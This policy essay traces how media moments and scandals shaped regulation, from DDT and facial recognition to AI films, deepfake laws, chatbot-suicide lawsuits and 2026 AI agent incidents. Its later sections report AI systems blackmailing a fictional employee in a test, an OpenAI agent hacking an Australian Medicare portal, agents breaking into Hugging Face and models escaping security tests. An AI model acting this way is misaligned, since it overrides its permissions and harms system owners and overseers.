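Expiry dates help whichever side can better organize for the renewal. Patashnik recommends them for benefits that will quickly gain strong supporters, and recommends making policies permanent when their beneficiaries are scattered. By that reasoning, most safety regulation should be permanent. An expiry date on surveillance powers, however, can help reformers, as it did with the NSA's phone records program.

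Recent agency rules in the United States are especially vulnerable when the governing party changes. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a new Congress and president can cancel rules issued in the last 60 legislative days of the previous administration, which can span months. The Senate can debate each cancellation for no more than ten hours, and a minority can't block it. The agency then can't issue a replacement in "substantially the same form." According to The Regulatory Review's *The CRA is a Payday for Congressional Republicans* (2025), uncertainty about the phrase's meaning has deterred agencies from addressing crucial topics.

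Congress had used this procedure successfully only once before Donald Trump's first term, according to *Half of 2025's public laws are Biden rule killers*, by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation. Congress then canceled 16 rules in 2017 and 2018, and 16 of the first 31 laws it passed in 2025 canceled rules from the end of Joe Biden's presidency.

How much of a reform lasts can therefore depend on when in the election cycle it is finished. Suppose a scandal breaks in the spring of a presidential election year and an agency finishes a rule that December. If the other party wins the presidency and both chambers of Congress, it can cancel the rule within weeks. It could not use this procedure against a rule finished a year earlier, or against a statute.

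### Rules that outlive their reasons

A rule can also last too long. *Policy Shock*, a comparative volume on how industrialized democracies changed their regulations after oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, finds that responses varied widely, from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to stricter standards and reorganized agencies. A cosmetic measure may survive for decades because it doesn't burden anyone enough for them to fight it, so survival alone doesn't show that a rule is useful. The link between a rule and a crisis may also be uncertain. In *Recalibrating risk*, a chapter of the book, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) describe their examples as only "arguably crisis-driven."

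A crisis can lead to a new rule by revealing evidence or by changing people's views about what is acceptable, and the difference matters when someone proposes to repeal the rule. If a government banned a chemical because one study found that it caused cancer, better studies could remove the reason for the ban. But if people supported the ban because they had decided that companies should not expose children to any avoidable risk, a lower estimate of the risk would not by itself justify repeal.

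A rule can also gain a new justification. Congress imposed a national speed limit in 1974 to save fuel during the oil crisis. The shortage was long over when Congress repealed the limit in 1995, but by then supporters were defending it as a way to prevent road deaths.

Kuran and Sunstein expect rules to survive after scientists discredit the fears behind them. Patashnik and Zelizer, writing in 2013, expected laws passed in response to a crisis to be more vulnerable. They thought that if the stock market were booming ten years later, opponents could dismiss the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crash, as a response to a distant emergency.

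Research on repeals gives some support to Kuran and Sunstein. In *Undoing Past Policies*, Ragusa reports that he and Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years and found that repeal bills were less likely to pass either chamber than new laws, amendments, reauthorizations or spending bills. Repeals succeeded mainly when a united party had just regained power after a long absence, and they found little evidence that repeals were attempts to fix defective laws. This suggests that a bad rule isn't much more likely to disappear than a good one. But legislators may fix bad rules by amending them, which a study of repeals would miss.

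A long period without accidents might mean either that a preventive rule works or that the danger has passed, so it can be hard to tell whether the rule is still needed. Regulators can look for near misses or compare places with and without the rule. A mandatory review every ten years would force them to check, but it would also give the industry a date to prepare for, when the public may have forgotten why the rule exists.

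### What survived in the best-known cases

The table classifies the main cases by what happened at each level. It leaves out works with no clear link to a law, such as *The Social Dilemma*. A dash means there is too little evidence to classify the case at that level.

| Moment and reform | Attention | Opinion | Text of the law | Enforcement and practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Silent Spring*; DDT ban | Narrowed to DDT and related chemicals | — | Survived | DDT use ended on crops, but farmers switched to other chemicals |
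| Three Mile Island; reactor safety | Returned with later accidents | Support for nuclear power fell, then recovered | Largely survived | The industry's inspection body still operates |
| Fukushima; German phase-out | — | — | Survived an energy crisis | Completed in 2023 |
| Snowden; US phone records | Faded | — | The power and its new limits lapsed in 2020 | The NSA ended the program in 2019 |
| *WarGames*; 1984 directive | — | — | Congress overrode it in 1987 | The NSA lost its leading role |
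| *WarGames* and the 414s; computer crime law | — | — | Survived and expanded | Narrower since 2021 |
| Sulfanilamide; 1938 drug law | — | — | Survived and expanded | Kept thalidomide off the American market |
| *Mr Bates*; exonerations | — | — | Survived | Compensation incomplete in January 2026 |
| *The Anxious Generation*; Australian age limit | Spread abroad | Parents' support steady after three months | In force, with court challenges pending | Most children still used the platforms after three months |

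The text of the law lasted in most of these cases, but its effects varied much more. American farmers and Australian children, for instance, found substitutes that the law did not cover or that regulators had not stopped.

The sample probably makes laws look more durable than they are, because a law that Congress soon repealed is unlikely to become famous. The one clear reversal in the table, the 1984 directive, was a presidential order that Congress had never voted for.

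Some of these reforms have also had much more time to fail than others. The DDT ban has lasted more than half a century, while Australia's age limit has been in force for less than a year. If the age limit follows the pattern of major American laws, its risk of repeal will keep rising for most of the next decade.

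## Films, books and open letters about AI

Most works meant to warn people about AI date from 2023 or later, so it is too early to judge how long their effects will last. We can still ask how many people each one reached, whether any official read or watched it, and whether a rule changed as a result. Several had small audiences that included powerful people.

### Two letters in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's best model. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) credits the physicist Max Tegmark with the initiative.

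No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched his own AI company that year. But in April a dozen members of the European Parliament, including those leading its work on the EU's AI Act, answered with a letter of their own. They rejected some of the more alarmist statements but shared the concern about very powerful systems and promised rules for such systems. Their reply is good evidence that the original letter reached the people writing the law, but weaker evidence that it changed the law, because EU governments had already agreed in December 2022 to cover general-purpose AI, and the success of ChatGPT gave legislators the same reason to act.

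That May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to Parliament in September. Eight days after the statement came out, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety. However, he had discussed existential threats with the heads of the same three companies six days before it appeared. Those private talks may have influenced him more than the statement did.

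### A film at Camp David

The best-known story about a film and AI policy comes from Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, who told the Associated Press that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine. If Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, Reed said, "he saw plenty more to worry about." On October 30, 2023, Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

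Reed's wording suggests that Biden was worried before he saw the film. The film is also unlikely to have caused the order, because it opened in the United States on July 12 and the White House had announced by July 21 that it was developing one. Reagan's reaction to *WarGames* is much better documented, while Reed described only Biden's mood. Biden would almost certainly have signed an order without the film. The order lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025.

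### *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In April 2025, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published *AI 2027* online, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. In one of its two endings, the AI systems exterminate humanity. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the United States might have to pause AI development, Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going.

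Someone close to power also read *The Anxious Generation*, and a draft law followed within months. *AI 2027* reached a more senior official, but there is no sign that it changed the administration's policy. In September 2026 Trump was still calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX," as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. One explanation, from Kingdon's theory, is that a well-placed reader has little effect when the politics are hostile.

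*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, became a best seller in September 2025. It argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should agree to prohibit it. A year later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal agency for advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026). The ban matches the book's main demand, but the sponsors may have got the idea elsewhere, since the Future of Life Institute had collected signatures for a similar prohibition in October 2025.

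### *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American theaters on March 27, 2026. Co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asks AI executives, researchers and critics what kind of world his child will inherit. Tristan Harris, the most prominent speaker in *The Social Dilemma*, also appears. He hoped the new film would be the AI counterpart to that documentary and *An Inconvenient Truth*, according to Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*.

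Few people saw *The AI Doc* in theaters. The Numbers records $1.27 million in ticket sales over two weeks in 786 theaters. At $12 a ticket, about 106,000 people saw it, including an average of 69 per theater over the opening weekend.

The film became available for home viewing in April and arrived on Netflix on September 15. Harris's organization, the Center for Humane Technology, announced in *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) that "hundreds of millions of people" could now see it conveniently. That figure is the potential audience. The most-watched English-language film on Netflix that week, a Tyler Perry comedy, had 9.7 million views, according to The Futon Critic's *Netflix Top 10* (2026), so *The AI Doc* must have had fewer.

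A much friendlier film about AI has been far more popular. *The Thinking Game* follows researchers at Google DeepMind, which gave the director unusual access. Cohen (2026) reports in *There's a Hit Movie Set Deep Inside an AI Lab* that the film was nearing 300 million YouTube views by January 2026. A free YouTube view takes less commitment than a theater ticket, so the totals aren't directly comparable. Still, if documentaries strongly influenced public opinion of AI, one would expect this one to have left Americans less wary than they were that fall.

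Unlike *The Social Dilemma*, *The AI Doc* comes with policy demands. The film ends with a code that directs viewers to a campaign website. The Center for Humane Technology's page for the film offers a discussion guide, a movement to join and seven principles, including safety testing before release, legal liability for harm and limits agreed between countries. Screenings of *Gasland* seem to have mattered mainly where organizers used them, so this preparation could give *The AI Doc* more influence than one would expect from its audience figures. So far, though, no official is on record as having acted because of the film.

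Netflix released a second documentary, *AI Gone Wild*, on October 12. The 27-minute film reconstructs a July cyberattack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pozirekides (2026), promoting the film for Netflix in *New Instadoc Depicts AI Agents' Unprecedented Hugging Face Cyberattack*, writes that the attack may be the clearest warning yet. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, gave the filmmakers an interview but later said they had distorted the attack and wanted to scare people, according to Benchmark.pl's *Szef Hugging Face krytykuje dokument Netflixa* (2026).

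### September 2026 in Congress

*The AI Doc* reached Netflix during a burst of activity in Congress, and the timing made the film look influential to some of its opponents. In *What Are the Odds?*, published on the conservative site RedState, Becker (2026) linked the release to a bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems.

*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) traces the burst to September 8, a week before the film's Netflix release, so the release could not have started it. That day Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his equity, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, and Representative Ted Lieu was promoting a kill switch bill he had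 written with a Republican.

The heads of the leading companies had signed a warning similar to Coxon's in 2023, but the circumstances had since changed. By September 2026 AI agents had attacked real computer systems, and an election was eight weeks away. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressing for a vote on their bill to evaluate advanced AI, said the recent hacks had removed "lingering doubts." This suggests that the hacks caused at least part of the effect credited to Coxon.

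Warnings this extreme can also put officials off. One senior Democrat told Solender that people who bring such predictions usually undermine their own credibility, though the lawmaker supported a special committee on AI. As with earlier scandals, changing the agenda was much easier than changing the law. House Speaker Mike Johnson signaled that the House would not act on AI safety before a six-week recess.

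The 2023 letter may have had a slower effect by making its organizer, Tegmark, a familiar expert. Sanders arranged a private, bipartisan briefing for senators on September 16, as Curi (2026) reports in *Scoop*. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists Tegmark among the three speakers, along with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. But Tegmark and Hinton had been prominent for years before the letter, so they might have been invited anyway.

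### Did public opinion move with these works?

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table lists the results alongside the release dates of the works described above.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | Released since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | — |
| December 2022 | 38% | ChatGPT, two weeks earlier |
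| July–August 2023 | 52% | Pause letter, extinction statement, *Mission: Impossible* |
| August 2024 | 51% | None of these works |
| June 2025 | 50% | *AI 2027* |

Almost all of the increase in concern about AI came in the first eight months of 2023. Both letters came out in that period, but millions of people also first used ChatGPT or read about it then, and the surveys can't be used to separate the two effects. Concern then stayed level for two years, including the weeks after *AI 2027* came out.

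A poll from the fall of 2026, which used a different question, found widespread unease about the pace of AI development. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the AP-NORC Center reports that 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too quickly."

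The interviews took place from September 24 to 28, soon after Coxon's post and the film's arrival on Netflix. The center published no earlier result for the same question, so nobody can tell whether the figure had risen, or whether either event affected it. The film's Netflix audience was also probably too small to have changed the figure much. If the film had matched the 9.7 million views of that week's top film, and half of those views had come from different American adults, these viewers would make up less than 2 percent of the adult population. Even if all of them had switched to "too quickly," the total would have risen by less than two points, which is within the poll's margin of error of 2.9 points. The film could have had a larger effect through publicity, as *The Day After* did among people who never watched it.

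About eight in ten adults in the poll wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority, but the published results don't show how AI ranked against prices or health care, so they are little evidence of the issue's salience. Politicians may be more interested that neither party had much of an advantage to defend. Asked which party they trusted to handle AI, 39 percent said neither, while 23 percent chose the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans.

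### The public, the press and Congress

A film that gets people talking about AI could influence Congress if members follow public discussion. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) tested whether they did from 2017 to 2019. He compared 4.9 million Twitter posts about AI by members of the public with 1,477 by members of Congress and 5,773 articles in *The New York Times*, using statistical models to see whether changes in one group's attention predicted later changes in another's. Public attention predicted congressional attention, and this was the strongest relationship among the three groups, so the public appeared to lead Congress more than the press did.

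However, this held only when people discussed AI in general or its economic benefits. Public discussion of AI's social and ethical implications, which included safety, did not predict what Congress talked about. One reason may be that the public rarely discussed them. About 5 percent of the public's posts were about ethics, compared with 28 percent of those from Congress.

These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to move Congress by alarming the public, but they cover the years before ChatGPT. Members of Congress combined posted about AI little more than once a day, and posting takes much less commitment than holding a hearing. Schiff also warns that his methods give only limited evidence of causation.

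In Sweden, politicians left much of the early debate about AI to others. Bruinsma and colleagues found 74 newspaper opinion articles mainly about AI that were published before late October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians 14. An open letter signed by researchers may have more influence in such a debate than in one about taxes or immigration, where politicians already have settled positions.

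### Panic and distraction

Critics accuse these works of misleading people about AI and of distracting them from the harm it already does. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes a newsletter called *AI Panic*, makes the first charge against *The AI Doc* in her Techdirt review. She says Roher lets his interviewees predict catastrophe without challenging them, and she disputes three claims in particular:

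- An interviewee says that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail a fictional employee "on its own." Weiss-Blatt replies that researchers went through hundreds of prompts to produce that behavior.
- Another says that selling a sandwich involves more regulation than developing AI. She points out that consumer protection, civil rights and many other laws already apply to AI.
- The journalist Karen Hao warns that data centers could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt notes that Hao had to correct a figure on water use in her book that was wrong by a factor of 4,500.

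The first objection is fair, because viewers can't judge an experiment without knowing how the researchers set it up. The second is only partly convincing, because the laws she lists mostly deal with harm from particular uses of AI, while the slogan is about checking a product before anyone can buy it. The third concerns a present-day harm, so the film can't be ignoring such harms altogether. The film also interviews prominent critics of AI's current effects, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender.

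In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023), Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, make a broader version of the argument. They say that new technologies tend to provoke exaggerated fears, which fade as people become familiar with them, so policymakers should hold back on regulation. The center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which receives funding from technology companies and usually opposes precautionary regulation. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but people call a fear a panic after it proves unfounded, so a list of panics leaves out cases like thalidomide, where the harm was real. In the Pew surveys, concern about AI also stayed level from 2023 to 2025 while many more people started using it, which doesn't fit the predicted decline.

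Harris defends fear as a way to change AI companies' incentives. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he describes AI development as an arms race in which each competitor fears losing to the others. He thinks they will behave differently once they are more afraid of everyone losing. This argument justifies raising the alarm only if the danger is real, which his critics deny. His organization has a better answer to the charge of distraction, because most of its seven principles concern issues such as jobs, personal data and products that imitate people.

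Gebru and her colleagues at the DAIR Institute, a research group, made the best-known argument that hypothetical harms from AI distract from concrete ones. In their reply to the 2023 pause letter, they urged people to focus on the concrete harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction cause such distraction in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made readers more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more to begin with.

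News coverage of AI raises existential risk less often than most other kinds of harm. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-related and cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, largely because of paywalls, and they counted a passing mention the same as a front-page warning. Bruinsma and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sweden, where opinion writers put more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onward.

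Warnings about extinction could still distract officials from present harms. A reader can worry about both extinction and discrimination, but a committee that spends a morning on one has less time for the other. To test this, researchers would need to compare the number of hearings and staff assignments devoted to present harms before and after a warning such as Coxon's.

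## AI scandals and accidents, and the rules that followed

Warnings about extinction concern something that hasn't happened, but other controversies over AI began with people the technology had already harmed. The oldest, over facial recognition, has gone through bans, voluntary pauses by companies, and repeals.

### Facial recognition

In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified between 20.8 and 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

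In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini reported a second audit, which included a comparison group that most media moments lack. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, which cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of these women. Without an earlier measurement of those two products, nobody can tell whether they had been improving too. Still, the gap is good evidence that public criticism led the three named companies to fix the problem.

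Some local governments banned the technology rather than settle for better software. In May 2019, San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union had campaigned since 2016 for cities to control police surveillance, and in 2018 it found that Amazon's software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with arrest photos. By 2022, roughly two dozen state and local governments had imposed bans, according to LexisNexis' *Cities, States Easing Off Facial Recognition Bans* (2022).

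Shalini Kantayya's documentary *Coded Bias*, the best-known film on the subject, came too late to start this movement. It premiered in January 2020 and reached Netflix in spring 2021. Buolamwini (2019) testified to Congress on May 22, eight days after San Francisco's vote, and Illinois had regulated the collection of face scans since 2008, though PBS's *Coded Bias* presents her testimony as part of a push for the first American legislation on facial recognition. Official attention also helped the film come about. In an interview republished in Actipedia's *Coded Bias* (2021), Kantayya recalls, "I didn't know I actually had a film until Joy testified before Congress."

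In the month of the premiere, *The New York Times* revealed that Clearview AI had copied more than three billion photographs from websites so that police could search them for a face. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM did not stop selling facial recognition to the police until June 2020, within three weeks of a Minneapolis police officer's murder of George Floyd. The protests over his death explain the timing better than the Clearview story or the film. The earlier audits probably help explain why the companies chose to give up this product.

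The Clearview story has a closer match in European law, the AI Act's ban on building face databases with images scraped from the internet. The European Commission's 2021 draft did not include the ban. Parliament added it, and it has applied since February 2025. It fits Clearview's business almost exactly, but by then several national regulators had ruled against the company, and their cases may have influenced legislators more than the original article did.

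#### The repeals

New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again 19 months later. Dave (2022), in *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*, reports that homicides there were 67 percent higher over two years than over the previous two. The police superintendent said officers needed the technology to solve them. Virginia ended its ban on local police use after a year. Dave also points to more lobbying by developers.

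The reversals of facial recognition bans were partial. The Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022), written for companies that sell the technology, notes that New Orleans allowed it only for criminal investigations and under new "guardrails." California's ban covered only police body cameras and was due to expire in 2023. CPO Magazine's *Facial Recognition Bans Begin To Fall Around the US* reports that a state senate attempt to make it permanent failed. San Francisco, Boston and Portland, Oregon, kept their bans.

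The success of the audits provided one argument for repeal. LexisNexis lists better accuracy across skin tones, along with rising crime, among the reasons governments loosened their rules. A ban that people support because software makes racially biased mistakes loses much of its justification once those mistakes become rare, but greater accuracy doesn't answer the objection to police identifying everyone on a street. *Gender Shades* supplied evidence of biased mistakes, and campaigners often used it to win bans meant to prevent that kind of surveillance.

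Enforcement was also weaker than the text of these rules suggests. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. In 2025 it reported that New Orleans officers had received live alerts from a private camera network, despite the limits in the city's 2022 ordinance.

### Sexual deepfakes

In late January 2024, X users spread AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift. One post received about 47 million views before X suspended the account. Within a week, four senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who make or share such images. The senators linked the bill to the scandal by mentioning the Swift images at the start of their announcement.

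The Senate passed that bill unanimously in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Congress instead passed the Take It Down Act, which Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had introduced in June 2024. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The House approved it 409 to 2 in April 2025, and President Trump signed it in May.

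Two teenagers appear more often than Swift in the history of the bill that passed. In October 2023, a classmate made fake nude images of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, and shared them on Snapchat. Her family tried for months to get them removed, until Cruz's office contacted the company. Boys at a New Jersey high school made similar images of Francesca Mani the same month. Both girls campaigned for the bill, and its 48-hour rule addresses the delay Berry's family faced.

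Legislation was under way before any of these cases. Virginia and California had passed laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019, about ten states had them by the time of the Swift images, and Representative Joe Morelle had introduced a federal bill in May 2023. The states would probably have continued to pass such laws without a celebrity scandal, but it is less certain that Congress would have passed one by 2025.

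Publicity alone doesn't seem to explain the two federal bills' different outcomes, since both followed the same scandals and passed the Senate without opposition. One visible difference is that Melania Trump campaigned for the Take It Down Act in early 2025, when the House majority had strong reason to please the White House. Large platforms, including Meta and Snap, also endorsed it. Civil liberties groups objected that people could use the 48-hour rule to remove lawful posts, but they had far less influence in that Congress.

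#### Grok

The next scandal came before all of the new law was in force. Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. The American removal rule did not apply until May 2026, because Congress had given platforms a year to prepare.

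Governments that already had applicable laws responded fastest. In January 2026 Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act. British ministers also announced that they would bring into force a law Parliament had passed in 2025 that made it an offense to create such images. Their plan to ban "nudification" tools dated from December 2025, before the scandal became international news.

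X restricted the feature within about two weeks. The Senate again passed the DEFIANCE Act unanimously on January 13 and sent it to the House, where the earlier version had died. The scandal changed a company's product and the start date of an existing British offense much sooner than it could produce a new law.

### Chatbots and teenagers' deaths

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI character. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. The companies disputed responsibility, and the allegations don't establish what caused either death. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case.

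State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243, California's bill on companion chatbots, in January 2025, three months after Garcia's lawsuit and seven months before the Raines'. Garcia supported the bill in person, and Padilla cited her son's death. The Raine case came too late to explain why the bill was introduced, but it made opposing the bill more awkward in the final weeks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it into law on October 13, 2025.

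The law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Families can sue over violations. These terms closely match the lawsuits. But legislators removed stricter provisions before the final vote, including one against reward techniques that keep users engaged, and some child safety groups withdrew their support. The text became weaker just when public anger was greatest. One would expect this if publicity helps a law to pass while lobbyists influence its details.

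On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill prompted by the same victims' cases. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Technology companies lobbied against it, and Newsom said it might in effect ban minors from using such tools. The two bills had the same publicity, legislature and governor, so their outcomes must have differed because of their contents.

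New York included rules on companion chatbots in its budget in May 2025, before the Raines sued. The rules also require a response to signs of suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the chatbot is not human. This suggests that some state would have legislated in 2025 even without the second lawsuit.

Federal officials reacted quickly but mostly without making rules. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children, and five days later Garcia and Adam Raine's father testified at a Senate hearing. In October Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. The next day Character.AI said it would stop letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a step that went further than California's law.

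### AI agents on other people's systems

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the event from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from another agency, it hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The government said the agent had not accessed anyone's medical history, claims or bank details.

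The delay became as much of a scandal as the breach:

- OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, 54 days after it happened.
- On September 10, another 29 days later, the company emailed an inbox meant for tips from the public.
- The agency that runs Medicare took almost 36 hours to notice the email.
- The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent it.

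#### How Australia's plans changed

Australia was already preparing AI rules, so its published plans help show what the breach may have added. In April 2026 the Australian Government said that established laws would remain the foundation for dealing with AI's risks (*Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory standards, but these covered electricity, grid connections and water, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). He also created an Office of AI to coordinate policy. The government's safety priorities that month were similarly general (Carolino, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*, 2026).

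In October, after the breach became public, a consultation paper covered safety. Companies that train large models in Australia would have to meet security requirements and report certain incidents, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). On November 10, Albanese went further and promised a dedicated AI safety regulator. McGuirk (2026) reports in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* that the regulator's standards would apply to every company offering the most advanced models in Australia, wherever it trains them. The standards would require security controls throughout development and rapid notice of incidents.

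The regulator could also penalize companies that refuse independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach, including one to consider making it a crime to fail to prevent an AI model's harmful conduct.

The breach probably changed the content of Australia's plans, not just their urgency. The notification duty suits this breach especially well, but it would have addressed only part of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to report within 72 hours of discovering the breach, as Australian law already requires for some other intrusions, the government would have heard at most about 26 days sooner. Most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done, so the proposed security controls may matter more than the duty to notify.

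Other influences also favored regulation. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reports that the government was already talking more forcefully about regulation before the breach, and planned AI laws from 2027. It had also already restricted social media despite American objections. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*, adds that at the United Nations that September, more than 20 countries backed a call for control of advanced models. But Albanese also wanted AI companies to invest in Australia, and said when he launched the standards that he was not trying to legislate for every risk.

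None of these proposals was binding on OpenAI in December 2026. The safety legislation was due in 2027, the government had not announced the size of the penalties, and McGuirk reports that it was unclear whether the breach was illegal under existing law.

#### Brussels and Washington

The European Union already had a law in place when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in summer 2026 that models had escaped from cybersecurity tests and entered other organizations' systems. The AI Act dates from 2024, and the Commission gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026. Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for more information in October and planned to open formal investigations as early as December. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that on December 6 the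 Commission was assessing their replies. Fines could reach 3 percent of annual sales.

The incidents could therefore lead to enforcement in Europe, while Australia first had to write a law. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act exempts such tests as research. If they are right, the Act may not cover this kind of accident, which no one had seen when legislators wrote the law.

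In the United States, the attack on Hugging Face and the public warnings of September put pressure on Congress. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings have met political intransigence. A day later, McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but unlikely to do so quickly. The table separates officials' statements and proposals in response to the agent incidents from new rules that companies had to follow.

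| Government | Statements, inquiries and proposals by early December 2026 | New binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | A safety regulator, penalties and a possible new crime, with legislation planned for 2027 | None |
| European Union | Requests for information, with formal investigations planned | None, but the AI Act was already in force |
| US Congress | Bills, briefings and calls for urgent action | None |

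### Rules without a public scandal

The US government's most forceful action on advanced models in 2026 came from the executive branch, before most of these events were public. In June an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to companies' best models up to 30 days before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

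The withdrawal preceded the attack on Hugging Face by weeks and the news of the Medicare breach by three months, so neither can explain it. Officials may have reacted to what they knew privately about the models. Outsiders can't easily check this because the administration refused to release information about the testing arrangement, The Information reported in November. A department used its existing powers to take two products off the market without a vote in Congress, and it reversed the decision just as easily within three weeks.

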